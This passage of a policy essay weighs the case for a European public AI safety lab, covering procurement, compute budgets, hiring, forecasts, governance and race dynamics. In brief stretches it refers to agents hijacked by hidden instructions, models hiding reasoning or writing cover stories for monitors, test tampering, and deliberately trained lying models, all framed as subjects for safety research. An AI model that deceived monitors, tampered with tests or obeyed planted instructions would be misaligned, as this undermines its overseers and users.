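The economist Heidi Williams found in a 2013 study that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of products such as diagnostic tests by about 20 to 30 per cent, even though the restrictions lasted two years at most. She compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had been in the public domain from the start. She also tracked the Celera genes before and after the public project resequenced them and the restrictions ended, which helps to rule out the possibility that Celera simply held less interesting genes. Williams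 and Bhaven Sampat later found no measurable effect of this kind from gene patents, so the result may depend on how Celera controlled access, and it does not show that every form of private ownership hinders research.

Openness probably helps later researchers in AI as it did in genetics. Singapore has used Apertus, for example, and researchers at EPFL built MeditronFO, a framework for medical models, partly on it. But the comparison with genetics holds less well for competition. The public genome weakened Celera because the two products were almost identical. A gene has the same sequence whoever reads it, so once the public laboratories had read it correctly, Celera could not release an improved version. AI companies release improved models several times a year, so a public model that catches up in January may be behind again by June.

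The Human Genome Project also had more money than Celera, its private competitor. It cost around $2.7 billion, although this paid for much more than sequencing, while Celera expected to spend a few hundred million. In AI, the companies have far more to spend than any public lab.

A few parts of AI do resemble the genome, because they are shared resources that stay useful for some time. One is a large collection of training text that excludes the work of publishers who object. Another is a library of known ways to hijack AI agents, provided it is released only after companies have had time to fix the weaknesses. If a public lab maintained these resources well and released them quickly, a company would gain little by keeping its own inferior version. The Bermuda rule would suit these resources much better than it would suit a finished chatbot.

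### What a customer can demand

Governments fund many hospitals and schools, and they can write transparency requirements into contracts without waiting for these institutions to start caring about transparency. Public bodies in the EU spend about 14 per cent of the union's GDP on goods and services, though AI is still a tiny part of that.

Suppose a city wants an AI agent to help process housing benefit. Before choosing a supplier, it could ask each bidder to let an independent tester try its agent on 500 old cases, including some with malicious instructions hidden in the applicants' documents. The contract could require the supplier to keep a record of every action, report serious errors within three days and give notice before it replaces the underlying model. Without that notice, the city might test one model and end up using another. The contract could also let the city hold back a fifth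 of the price until the agent had worked safely for six months.

The European Commission has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, so a small town does not need to write its own. But a clause that requires "appropriate" testing is not worth much unless somebody can say what a good test is. A public lab could supply the tests and help officials interpret the results. This would be a much cheaper way to influence companies than building a rival model.

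Lockwood doubts that governments can get the experts they need, since experts will leave for better-paid jobs unless the state offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. This is a fair warning, but the UK AI Security Institute has hired such experts. A group of its size could advise thousands of public buyers, but would be far too small to build a frontier model for them.

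Government contracts have the greatest effect when the supplier has to improve the product it sells to everyone. If a government insists on an agent that resists hidden instructions, the developer may well train its main model to do so, and private customers will benefit too. Other customers are less likely to benefit if the supplier can meet a requirement with paperwork or a separate version. Anthropic, for example, has made separate Claude Gov models for American national security agencies. It designed them to refuse less often when they work with classified material, so a government's requirements need not be stricter than those of other customers.

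A government's influence as a customer also depends on how much it spends. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each. Anthropic's was for two years, or at most 100 million a year. By February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about 14 billion dollars a year, so the contract could provide no more than about 0.7 per cent of it, a share a company can afford to lose. A single city or ministry would have even less influence, and European governments would need to agree on common terms before the largest companies had much reason to redesign anything for them.

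### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The most important dispute over government AI purchasing so far was about removing safeguards. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

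Both sides had serious arguments. The department argued that elected governments and the law should decide how a country defends itself, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose human targets by themselves, and that the law had not kept up with what AI could learn about people from data that is legally for sale. One could accept the department's principle and still think these two limits were wise.

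The Vanderbilt paper had warned that a contractor might withhold important technology because its leaders disagreed with the government, and gave this as a reason for the state to have its own AI. Lockwood replied by asking when a major technology company had ever done this. The dispute came close to being an example, although Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the military for most purposes. But a state that built its own model to escape a company's limits would make AI more obedient to the state, not necessarily more trustworthy.

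The contract gave the department little power over Anthropic, which turned down the money. The supply-chain label was a much greater threat, because it could force other military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Private customers can't make a comparable threat, so governments are more powerful buyers than their spending suggests. The same pressure could in principle make a company add a safeguard.

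The department also had other suppliers. Within a day of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said that its terms ruled out the same two uses, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. A company can hold out for a safeguard much more easily when the customer has no other supplier. An American public model good enough to switch to would have given the department one more alternative and made Anthropic's refusal even less of a problem for it.

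## Money, computing power, access and time

A government-backed lab can influence companies only if its work is good enough to use. That takes money, chips, skilled staff and access to advanced models, and frontier labs have far more of all four. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues worked out what a European lab would need to compete with the leading companies' computing infrastructure by 2026. They arrived at 31.5 billion euros over three years:

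| | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | 6.5 |
| Connections between chips | 5 |
| Staff | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1 |
| **Total** | **31.5** |

They assumed that the lab would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, at about 65,000 euros apiece, and employ 3,000 people at an average cost of 500,000 euros a year. The energy figure looks too high, since their stated assumptions about price and consumption give about 0.9 billion euros, but it has little effect on the total. Chips, connections and buildings make up almost four fifths of the total, and free electricity would have reduced it by less than 5 per cent.

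This estimate is now out of date. The GB200 was a next-generation chip in 2024. The benchmark was the campuses of 100,000 GB200s that OpenAI and xAI expected to have by 2025. Companies have since ordered far more computing power, so matching them at the end of 2026 would probably cost more.

### What EFAI can afford

EFAI is much smaller, with initial funding that Telecompaper puts at over one billion euros, about 3 per cent of CFG's estimate. Private partners have spread their 800 million euros over five years, or 160 million a year. At CFG's rate of 500,000 euros per person, that would pay for 320 people if the lab bought nothing else.

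Le Fil IA reports that governments will contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running all year (100 million ÷ 8,760 hours). CFG's lab would have had 400,000 chips, about 35 times as many. If renting a chip cost 2 euros an hour, the public contribution would still be worth 200 million euros a year, more than the private partners' annual payments.

Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1, a family of models released in July 2024, show roughly what EFAI could do with these hours. Training took about 31 million GPU-hours for the version with 405 billion weights, 7 million for the one with 70 billion and about 1.5 million for the one with 8 billion. In a year, EFAI could repeat the largest run three times, the middle one 14 times or the smallest almost 70 times. It could therefore train models as large as the best open ones of 2024, but could not match today's frontier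 models. Its models would probably be better than those of 2024 because chips and training methods have improved.

For the largest training runs, the hours also have to be on one machine, because chips exchange results constantly during training and the connections between distant sites are usually too slow. If governments spread EFAI's hours over six supercomputers, with about 1,900 chips on each, the lab could still run many small experiments, but repeating the largest Llama run on one of those machines would take almost two years instead of four months.

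Frontier labs have far more money and computing power. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of 175 to 185 billion dollars that year, mostly on servers and data centres. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of EFAI's initial funding about every two and a half days. These comparisons are rough, because chips differ and companies use much of their capacity to serve customers. But even a tenth of Anthropic's million chips would be nearly nine times EFAI's reported share.

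### The gigafactory call

Europe plans to build much larger computing centres. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. It offered 10 billion euros of public money and hoped to attract another 20 billion from private investors, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about 1 billion of the 30 billion was committed.

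Most of the difference comes from the payment schedule. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) describes two phases. In phase one, up to four smaller sites can each receive 100 million euros from the EU, and up to three larger sites can each receive 200 million, for a total of 1 billion. Phase two offers 400 million per smaller site and 800 million per larger site, another 4 billion in total. Member states would match both amounts, bringing the public total to 10 billion. But most of this money has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Open Future (2026) had warned a month earlier that announcements about AI investment often mix actual spending with pledges, as this call does.

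Governments would spend the money on computing time, hoping that a guaranteed customer will persuade investors to build the gigafactories. The Commission expects each one to need at least 4 to 5 billion euros, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A larger gigafactory could earn up to 2 billion from public customers under the scheme, so its owners would have to find at least another 2 to 3 billion.

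Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories have been slow to arrive. The Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and consortia often submit at the last moment. The second extension is more worrying. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that bidders for the larger sites now have until 30 December because they need more time to prepare. They include a substantial consortium of the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and other companies.

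The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the winners will have up to 18 months to start operating. If EFAI starts on time, it will have been running for about a year when the first gigafactory opens in mid-2028.

Even then, safety researchers will have to compete for time with start-ups, industry and public authorities. Governments could reserve some of the hours they buy for safety work. Press reports describe each site as having at least 100,000 advanced chips. Five per cent of a 100,000-chip site would provide about 44 million GPU-hours a year, nearly half of EFAI's reported allocation. Reserving these hours would be a fairly cheap way to expand the lab, since governments plan to buy the time anyway.

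### What different kinds of safety research need

How much the gap matters depends on the research. Some important questions need only a few mathematicians, while others need a model that only one company has:

| What the research needs | Example | Could EFAI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proving when a system has no incentive to deceive | Yes |
| Small models | Comparing the effects of different rewards | Yes, with dozens of full training runs |
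| Open-weight models | Tracing a false answer to patterns inside the network | Yes, for most models |
| Frontier models | Testing whether the most capable agents hide their reasoning | Only if companies grant access |
| Inside access to training | Finding which reward taught a commercial model to deceive | Only in partnership with its developer |

Small models are useful because a lab can train many copies and change one thing at a time. EFAI could, for example, train 20 programming agents on the same data and vary only how strictly it checks for tampering with tests. If cheating appeared only below a certain level of checking, that finding would help other developers set up their own training. Repeating a frontier lab's full training run 20 times to answer such a question would be extremely expensive.

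A public lab could also build faulty models on purpose. One team might secretly train a model to lie about a particular subject, then ask another team to find the fault with the best available inspection tools. Because the first team knows what the fault is, it can measure how often the tools work. This is much harder with a commercial model, because nobody knows how many faults it has.

Open-weight models spare researchers the cost of pre-training. Researchers can examine the models' internal patterns, retrain them with different rewards and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. The best ones are months behind the leading public models, so they are good enough for studying many questions about agents. But most developers withhold the training data and intermediate versions, which makes it hard to discover when an unwanted behavior first appeared. Fully open models such as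 Apertus are less capable but better suited to that question.

A lab of EFAI's size could therefore do serious work in the first three categories. These include most of the neglected approaches that CFG wanted a public lab to explore, at least until those approaches need to compete with commercial systems. EFAI could also test promising methods on models with hundreds of billions of weights, which universities usually can't do.

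### Questions that only frontier labs can study

Some dangers may appear only in very capable models. A weak model cannot write a convincing cover story, so catching all of its attempts is an easy test for a monitor. If Mills's sources are right that the most advanced internal models sometimes write such stories, researchers need those models, or equally capable ones, to find out whether the monitor works.

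Researchers can try to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller ones. Suppose models of increasing size hide their reasoning in 1, 3 and 9 per cent of tests. Researchers could reasonably expect a higher rate in the next model and prepare for it. Rates of 0, 0 and 0 per cent would be more dangerous because they would look reassuring, even though researchers could not tell whether the problem would never occur or would begin with the next model.

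Access agreements could reduce this problem without giving a public lab the weights. Researchers could send an experiment to the company, which would run it on its own machines and return the results. For more sensitive work, they could use a secure room at the company's offices. Government testing institutes already have privileged access to some models before release, but researchers studying why a model behaves as it does need different access from safety testers. Intermediate versions of the model, saved during training, and records of what training rewarded would be most useful. With these, a researcher could find when a model began to deceive and compare the rewards before and after that point.

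An agreement would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since the strongest ones may never be released. It should let researchers publish unwelcome findings once the company has had time to fix any security problem. Without that right, a public lab could spend years studying a company's models and be allowed to publish only the favourable results.

Companies have understandable reasons to refuse access. Outside researchers might leak trade secrets, and every additional person with access makes theft easier. A small lab also has little to offer in return, although a company whose own researchers are stuck on a safety problem may value free help. The EU has more bargaining power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and some of EFAI's researchers might qualify. This power is meant for checking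 compliance and investigating serious risks, so it would not support open-ended research, and it may not cover models that a company never offers in Europe.

### Hiring people without just raising pay

CFG's average staff cost of 500,000 euros a year would be unusually high for a public research institute, but it is well below what frontier labs pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about 1.5 million dollars per employee. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at salaries of up to 145,000 pounds. It has still recruited good people, so some researchers accept less money for work they consider important. A lab that depends on such people will find it harder to keep them when they have families or when a company offers them ten times as much.

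Computing power can make up for part of the difference. Juijn and colleagues argue that academics have moved to companies largely because they wanted to test ideas at a larger scale. According to figures they cite, 71 per cent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13 per cent have left for the United States. Some of those who left might return for a well-equipped lab. With 11,400 chips shared among 300 researchers, EFAI could give each an average of 38, several times as many as most academics have.

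Higher public salaries may also raise what other employers have to pay researchers. Goolsbee (1998) studied how American government research spending affected scientists' pay in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most research money goes on salaries, and the number of qualified scientists grows slowly. When the government spends more, employers compete for much the same people, and part of the money raises wages instead of producing more research. Goolsbee found the effect was especially strong in fields connected with defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research public money produces could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

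Suppose 2,000 AI safety specialists each earn 500,000 euros, and a new public lab adds 100 million euros to the 1 billion that employers already spend on them. If employers cannot find more specialists, pay rises by 10 per cent and the amount of research stays the same. If higher pay attracts another 100 people to the field, about half the money buys additional research and the rest goes to raises for existing specialists. Companies and universities also have to pay more, so they may cut back on their own safety work.

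AI safety may have more spare talent than this suggests. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had funded only about three in five of the teams it shortlisted, so some capable teams wanted to do the work but lacked the money. Mathematicians, physicists and economists can also retrain faster than a country can produce new aeronautical engineers. EFAI would add more research by hiring these people than by outbidding Google DeepMind for its safety team, and would probably need only a few recruits from frontier labs.

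### Research that may finish too late

EFAI plans to begin in the second quarter of 2027. In the worst case for its founders, AI systems could be doing most AI research before the lab has finished hiring.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every forecaster involved thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, EFAI's first research programme will overlap with the most important period in AI's history, and most of its five-year plan will come afterwards.

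Such precise dates warrant caution. Before this update, even the group member who expected such AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance of their arriving before 2029. The forecast has since moved a long way, and it could move back. The group's main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one lab, and that speedup may not apply elsewhere or continue at the same pace.

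OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI has an interest in reporting progress, and people choose which tasks to give the agents, so these figures do not mean that AI can do 46 per cent of research.

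They are still striking, because long projects consist of many short tasks. Suppose a project needs five tasks in a row, each with the same chance of success. At 23 per cent per task, an agent would finish the project about once in 1,550 attempts. At 46 per cent, it would finish about once in 50, which is 32 times as often but still far too rarely to replace a researcher. Modest improvements on short tasks could therefore lead rather suddenly to agents that can work alone for days.

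A public lab can take these forecasts into account without fully believing them. For example, a one-year project might do 10 units of good and a five-year project 40, unless AI advances so quickly that nobody needs the longer project's results. If the chance of such fast progress is 50 per cent, the longer project would still do 20 units of good on average, twice as much as the shorter one. The shorter project is better only if that chance exceeds 75 per cent. EFAI can therefore justify some long-term work, but it should also have projects that could produce something useful in 2027, such as better tests for hidden reasoning.

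A new public lab could save time by funding existing teams while it builds its own. A university group with a working prototype could start using public chips within weeks, whereas a new lab may spend its first year finding a director, agreeing on salaries and setting up secure systems. Funding existing teams might therefore produce the lab's first useful result a year earlier.

### Could AI researchers help small labs catch up?

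Fast progress may have some benefit for a small lab. If AI can do the work of skilled researchers, a public lab no longer has to outbid frontier labs for people. It could buy or run thousands of AI researchers and direct them to problems that companies neglect.

At current prices, it would be expensive for EFAI's researchers to use as much AI as OpenAI's do. OpenAI's median researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or 600,000 dollars a year over 250 working days. For 300 EFAI researchers, that would come to 180 million dollars a year, about as much as the private partners pay. OpenAI itself pays only what it costs to run the models, and its researchers can also use internal models that outsiders can't buy.

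Prices may fall quickly, however. Juijn and colleagues noted that GPT-4o mini, released 16 months after the original GPT-4, seemed to perform comparably and cost 100 to 200 times less. If prices for research agents fall similarly, work that is barely affordable in 2026 could be cheap by 2028. EFAI could also run open-weight models on its own chips. Either way, it would get capable research agents later than the frontier labs, which is a serious disadvantage in a race to build the best model. The delay matters less for a tool that finds security holes in hospital software, because the tool can be useful to the hospital even if its developer is behind OpenAI.

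AI agents that do research more cheaply than people might make the shortage of chips worse. If they produce ten times as many promising ideas but each idea needs a large training run, the lab with the most chips can test the most ideas. Frontier labs would then gain more from automated research than EFAI would. But in theory and software verification, a computer can often check a proof without training a new model, so a small lab with plenty of AI mathematicians could make rapid progress on systems with mathematical guarantees.

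### One large lab or many small ones

CFG proposes to address Europe's disadvantages by concentrating money and chips. Juijn and colleagues argue that a large investment is the more conservative choice. They expect users to favor the best AI models so heavily that a slightly worse model may find almost no users. On this view, a lab that spends a tenth of what it needs may achieve much less than a tenth of the benefit. If the large lab fails, its owners can recover some of the money by renting out the chips.

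The argument is strong for a lab that wants to sell a frontier model, but it is no reason to think a smaller sum is useless for research, because a proof or an inspection method does not need market share. The plan to recover money by renting out chips is also risky. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the rental value of old ones can fall quickly, and a failed lab might have to rent them out when many other data centres are opening.

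Britain is funding smaller efforts, with 60 million pounds for labs at Oxford and University College London. This is about 70 million euros, so CFG's budget would pay for roughly 450 programmes of that size. Small labs can start quickly and pursue ideas that a committee of seven governments might consider too strange. If one fails, the loss is modest and its researchers can join another. But a promising method may stay in a university because the lab doesn't have enough chips to test it on a large model.

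EFAI's budget falls between these two strategies. If the seven founding countries divided 100 million GPU-hours equally, each would get about 14 million, which is enough to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 twice but not enough to train the largest version once. If they pooled the hours, dozens of small teams could use them for most of the year, with a few months set aside for large tests of whatever had worked. The seven governments would then have to agree on which teams get the chips, and in some years the best proposals may all come from the same two countries.

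## Who steers the public lab: political aims and state power

The governments that share out EFAI's chips will also decide what the lab is for. The case for a public lab assumes that they will choose better aims than companies do. Juijn and colleagues support this assumption partly by arguing that if more people have a say, AI is less likely to develop in a direction that only a small part of society supports. But they concede that governments often fail to pursue the common good.

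### Whose values count

Involving more countries doesn't necessarily bring in more views. Seven research ministers who all want a national AI industry may agree with one another more than any of them agrees with a nurse or a trade unionist at home. Elections tie a government's AI policy to public opinion only loosely, since hardly anyone votes on that issue alone. A five-year research programme may also outlast the government that approved it.

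Governments have their own interests in AI because they use it on their citizens. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted exceptions for the police, and the final AI Act lets police use the technology to look for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes. The act also exempts military and national security uses. There are respectable arguments for these exceptions, but under the blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, representatives of national governments would control the lab, and members of parliament would have no seat on its board.

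A lab could ask the public directly. Chatham House raises the possibility that a representative sample of humanity could help decide what AI safety research should cover. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something similar on a small scale in 2023, when they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias. The exercise covered one country, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. Still, a private company consulted more ordinary people about its model's values than most government AI projects have.

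China is a hard case for the view that public control is enough to make AI trustworthy and ethical. Since August 2023, a regulation has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not produce content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms national unity. The regulation also requires companies to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make their models more accurate. The official list of core socialist values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, and much of it would fit into a European ethics guideline. But the Communist Party decides what these words mean. A citizen who thinks freedom requires a chatbot to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square cannot take that argument to an independent court or press it in an election.

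A technical standard from February 2024 makes the duty measurable. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Their models should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions they are meant to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set they are meant to answer. A model that passes is lawful and, in the technical sense, well aligned, but the people best placed to question whether it is ethically aligned are not allowed to do so.

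The Chinese rule is also one of the clearest examples of a government changing what commercial developers build. China did not need a public lab to do this because it had legal power over companies that depended on its market.

Democratic governments also try to put values into models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of the ideology he wanted to keep out. Critics could reasonably call this demand ideological itself. But the order covers only government purchases, so companies can sell different models to everyone else. Opponents can also sue, and the next president can cancel the order. The two countries' policies differ much more in these limits on power than in the wording of the values.

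### Safety research at a Chinese state lab

Shanghai AI Laboratory is good evidence that a lab backed by an authoritarian state can do serious safety research. Founded in 2020, it develops open-weight models and publishes much of its research in English. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance together, like a 45-degree line on a graph, and that capability is currently far ahead.

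In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. The lab then tested recent Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and self-replication. For each area it set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the lab could not rule out yellow-line crossings for biological and chemical risks. Much of the report is similar to what British or American testers might write.

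The overlap makes sense, because the Chinese government has as much reason as any other to fear a home-made pathogen or an AI agent that escapes control. A state lab can study these dangers without embarrassing anyone important. But it is very unlikely to publish a test of how well AI helps the police find dissidents, or to recommend that models answer more political questions. So a government's support for safety research is weaker evidence about the dangers it poses to its own citizens than about those they share.

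European governments are far more tolerant of criticism, but the same distinction should worry EFAI's founders. Ministers will probably be happy to fund research on whether agents obey malicious instructions. They may be less keen on a study of mistakes in their own welfare, border or policing systems, where some of the people harmed by AI are those least able to complain.

### Two institutes change their names

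Mission drift is an institution's gradual shift from its founding aim to another. It can happen in democracies without any scandal. In 2025, the two leading government testing institutes changed their names within four months of each other.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Its founding plans had covered both dangerous capabilities and AI's wider effects on society. The government said the renamed institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also said a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

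The American change went further. In June the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained about censorship and regulation and said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it would also compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries and help guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

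The two institutes' published work changed less than their new names suggest. Before the renaming, they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ahead of release. In 2025, after the renaming, they found weaknesses in the two companies' agents and safeguards, which the companies repaired. The British institute launched the Alignment Project five months after its change of name. It also continued to study how AI persuades people, a topic that extends beyond security in the narrow sense, though its work on bias is harder to find.

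CAISI's choice of subjects shifted more visibly. In autumn 2025 it published a long comparison of American models with those from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models, a finding useful to any buyer. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party. This is a fair question about a Chinese model, but it would be more reassuring if CAISI examined political influence in American models just as closely.

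Some people think, with good reason, that the focus on security made both institutes stronger. Politicians of most parties care about national security, so an institute that protects it is more likely to survive an election. The American institute, created under President Biden, might well have closed if it had kept its old name and purpose. A security institute can also work with intelligence agencies and use classified knowledge, as the American government did on the nuclear classifier. A narrower remit also lets a small staff develop deeper expertise.

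Nobody can say what either institute would have done otherwise, and much of the work published in 2025 must have begun before the renaming. The evidence suggests that technical safety research in Britain survived comfortably and perhaps gained. The losses were in work on harms such as discrimination, which affect people every day but rarely count as threats to the state. Preventing such harms is part of trustworthy AI as the European guidelines define it. A European lab that followed the same path would still do valuable work, but it would quietly drop several of the guidelines' seven requirements.

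### From trustworthy AI to sovereign AI

Drift can also begin before a lab opens. EFAI's founders launched it at a summit where almost everyone was talking about competition. The Élysée put sovereign AI in its headline and, on the same day, published a call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness. Two days earlier, Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported an EU envoy's warning about the AI race. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026), which covered separate industrial projects announced there, used the phrase "win the AI race" in its headline.

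President Macron closed the summit by saying "we can win this race and we want to win this race", Hürriyet Daily News reports. Von der Leyen wanted Europe to direct its investments to "where the risks of dependency are the greatest", because America and China had restricted access to advanced technologies. Both were speaking about European technology in general, not stating EFAI's mission, but their remarks indicate what the lab's political sponsors will want to hear about at the next summit.

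The original aim of the Center for Future Generations (CFG) sounded only partly different. In its 2024 press release, CFG also hoped the lab would help Europe compete with the United States and China, but the first of its nine recommendations was to make trustworthy AI the core mission.

Some of the pressure toward competitiveness came from CFG's own plans. Petropoulos and colleagues' two basic requirements were that the lab should be able to advance the world's most capable AI responsibly "one day" and that it should improve European competitiveness and security "from day one". A director with those instructions would face the economic deadline first. Juijn and colleagues had also suggested that EU countries might borrow the money together. The lab would then have to pay for itself, which interpretability research seldom does in three years.

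Sovereignty can support trustworthiness. A hospital that runs a European model on European machines does not have to worry that a foreign government will cut off access, and its regulator can more easily demand to see how the developer trained the model. But the regulator gains little unless the developer opens its models to inspection.

### Another runner in the race

Even if a public lab keeps trustworthiness as its aim and becomes good enough to build frontier models, it could still make AI more dangerous, because every other developer would have one more rival to outrun.

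Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, and the team with the most left over wins. If all the teams know one another's capability and gain nothing when a rival wins, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.6 ahead of its nearest rival on the model's scale builds an AI with a 60 per cent chance of being safe. A public lab that then enters 0.2 behind the leader reduces that chance to 20 per cent, while one that enters 0.9 behind leaves it at 60 per cent.

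By this reasoning, EFAI is too small to frighten anyone into cutting corners. CFG's 30-billion-euro lab could become strong enough to do so, so its supporters should take the objection more seriously. Even a weak lab could narrow the gap between other teams by publishing methods that help the second-placed company more than the first.

Defenders of the public lab can reply that the leading companies are already close together, so another developer would make little difference. This is plausible, but every new entrant can tell itself the same thing. OpenAI's founders and later Anthropic's believed they could be trusted more than the companies already in the field, and both ended up in the race. A better reply is that a public lab could make safety easier for everyone, which in the model would let the leader be more careful without giving up its lead. But this is an argument for publishing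 safety methods, and a lab can do that without trying to build the most advanced systems.

### One central project

If having more competitors makes the AI race more dangerous, perhaps they should merge. Brundage sketches a plan for this in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing coalition of companies and countries would first build data centres secure enough to resist the most capable foreign intelligence services. It would then agree on how to keep AI safe, develop AI well beyond human intelligence, and distribute smaller versions of it around the world. He thinks that because everyone is exposed to the risk, everyone should share in the benefits and the project should be accountable to all of humanity.

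The practical argument for a single leading project is that it would have time to fix problems. At present, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher may work for different companies, and neither company can slow down without being overtaken. A project far ahead of everyone else could stop for months, because smaller projects would be unable to catch up even if they ignored safety completely.

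The same lead would make the project very tempting to seize. Brundage worries about someone taking it over, "and thereby possibly even the world". He also thinks governments would have to help protect it, perhaps with the US National Security Agency regularly attacking its defences to find weaknesses, but he acknowledges that this could let the security services take control of it. If the project became too secretive, other countries might see it as an attempt to race ahead, and respond by starting their own projects, which would restore the competition it was meant to end.

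Two people can agree about every technical question and still disagree about whether a single AI project is safer than several, if one trusts the project's controllers and the other expects a future president to seize it. Suppose, using invented figures, that five separate developers each have a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent. A single project with the same 4 per cent chance of an accident is safer only if the chance that whoever controls it will misuse it catastrophically is below about 15 per cent. This comparison leaves out the chance that the five companies' leaders might misuse their AI too.

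Brundage proposes that the public should know who can change the AI's goals, that staff should be able to expose false claims by their leaders, and that the project should remove leaders who deceive the public. He says he isn't sure the plan is right. These protections depend on courts, legislatures and a free press that the project could not intimidate, which would be hard to ensure if the project controlled the most powerful technology in the world.

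EFAI carries little of this risk because it would be one modest lab among many. That is a genuine advantage of being small.

### When partners set the agenda

Companies and a public lab can steer each other. Juijn and colleagues warn that some partner companies may try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. Chatham House sees a wider danger of capture, because big technology firms have more money and expertise than any public body that would work with them, and they hold information that body needs.

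EFAI is exposed to this because private partners seem to provide most of its cash. According to Paperjam's *IA*, an article from Luxembourg, the seven governments have yet to settle exactly what each will contribute. If a project needs salaries and new equipment as well as computing time, the partners can influence it without vetoing it, by choosing to pay for something else.

The usual defence of involving companies is that they bring knowledge and customers. An aircraft maker knows what could go wrong if an AI system helped design a wing, and has strong reasons to want a system that engineers can check. Researchers who never meet such users will probably build things nobody needs. Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore let companies advise the lab and pay for particular programmes, but not vote on its strategy. The distinction is useful, although a company that pays for half a programme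 can have influence without a vote. Much depends on who the partners are, because a company that buys AI usually gains from better evidence about which systems are safe, while one that sells AI may not.

### Owning the companies instead

All these difficulties arise because a public lab can only influence frontier labs. They can refuse it access, ignore its research or adopt only the parts that make money. A government that owned a frontier lab could tell it what to do.

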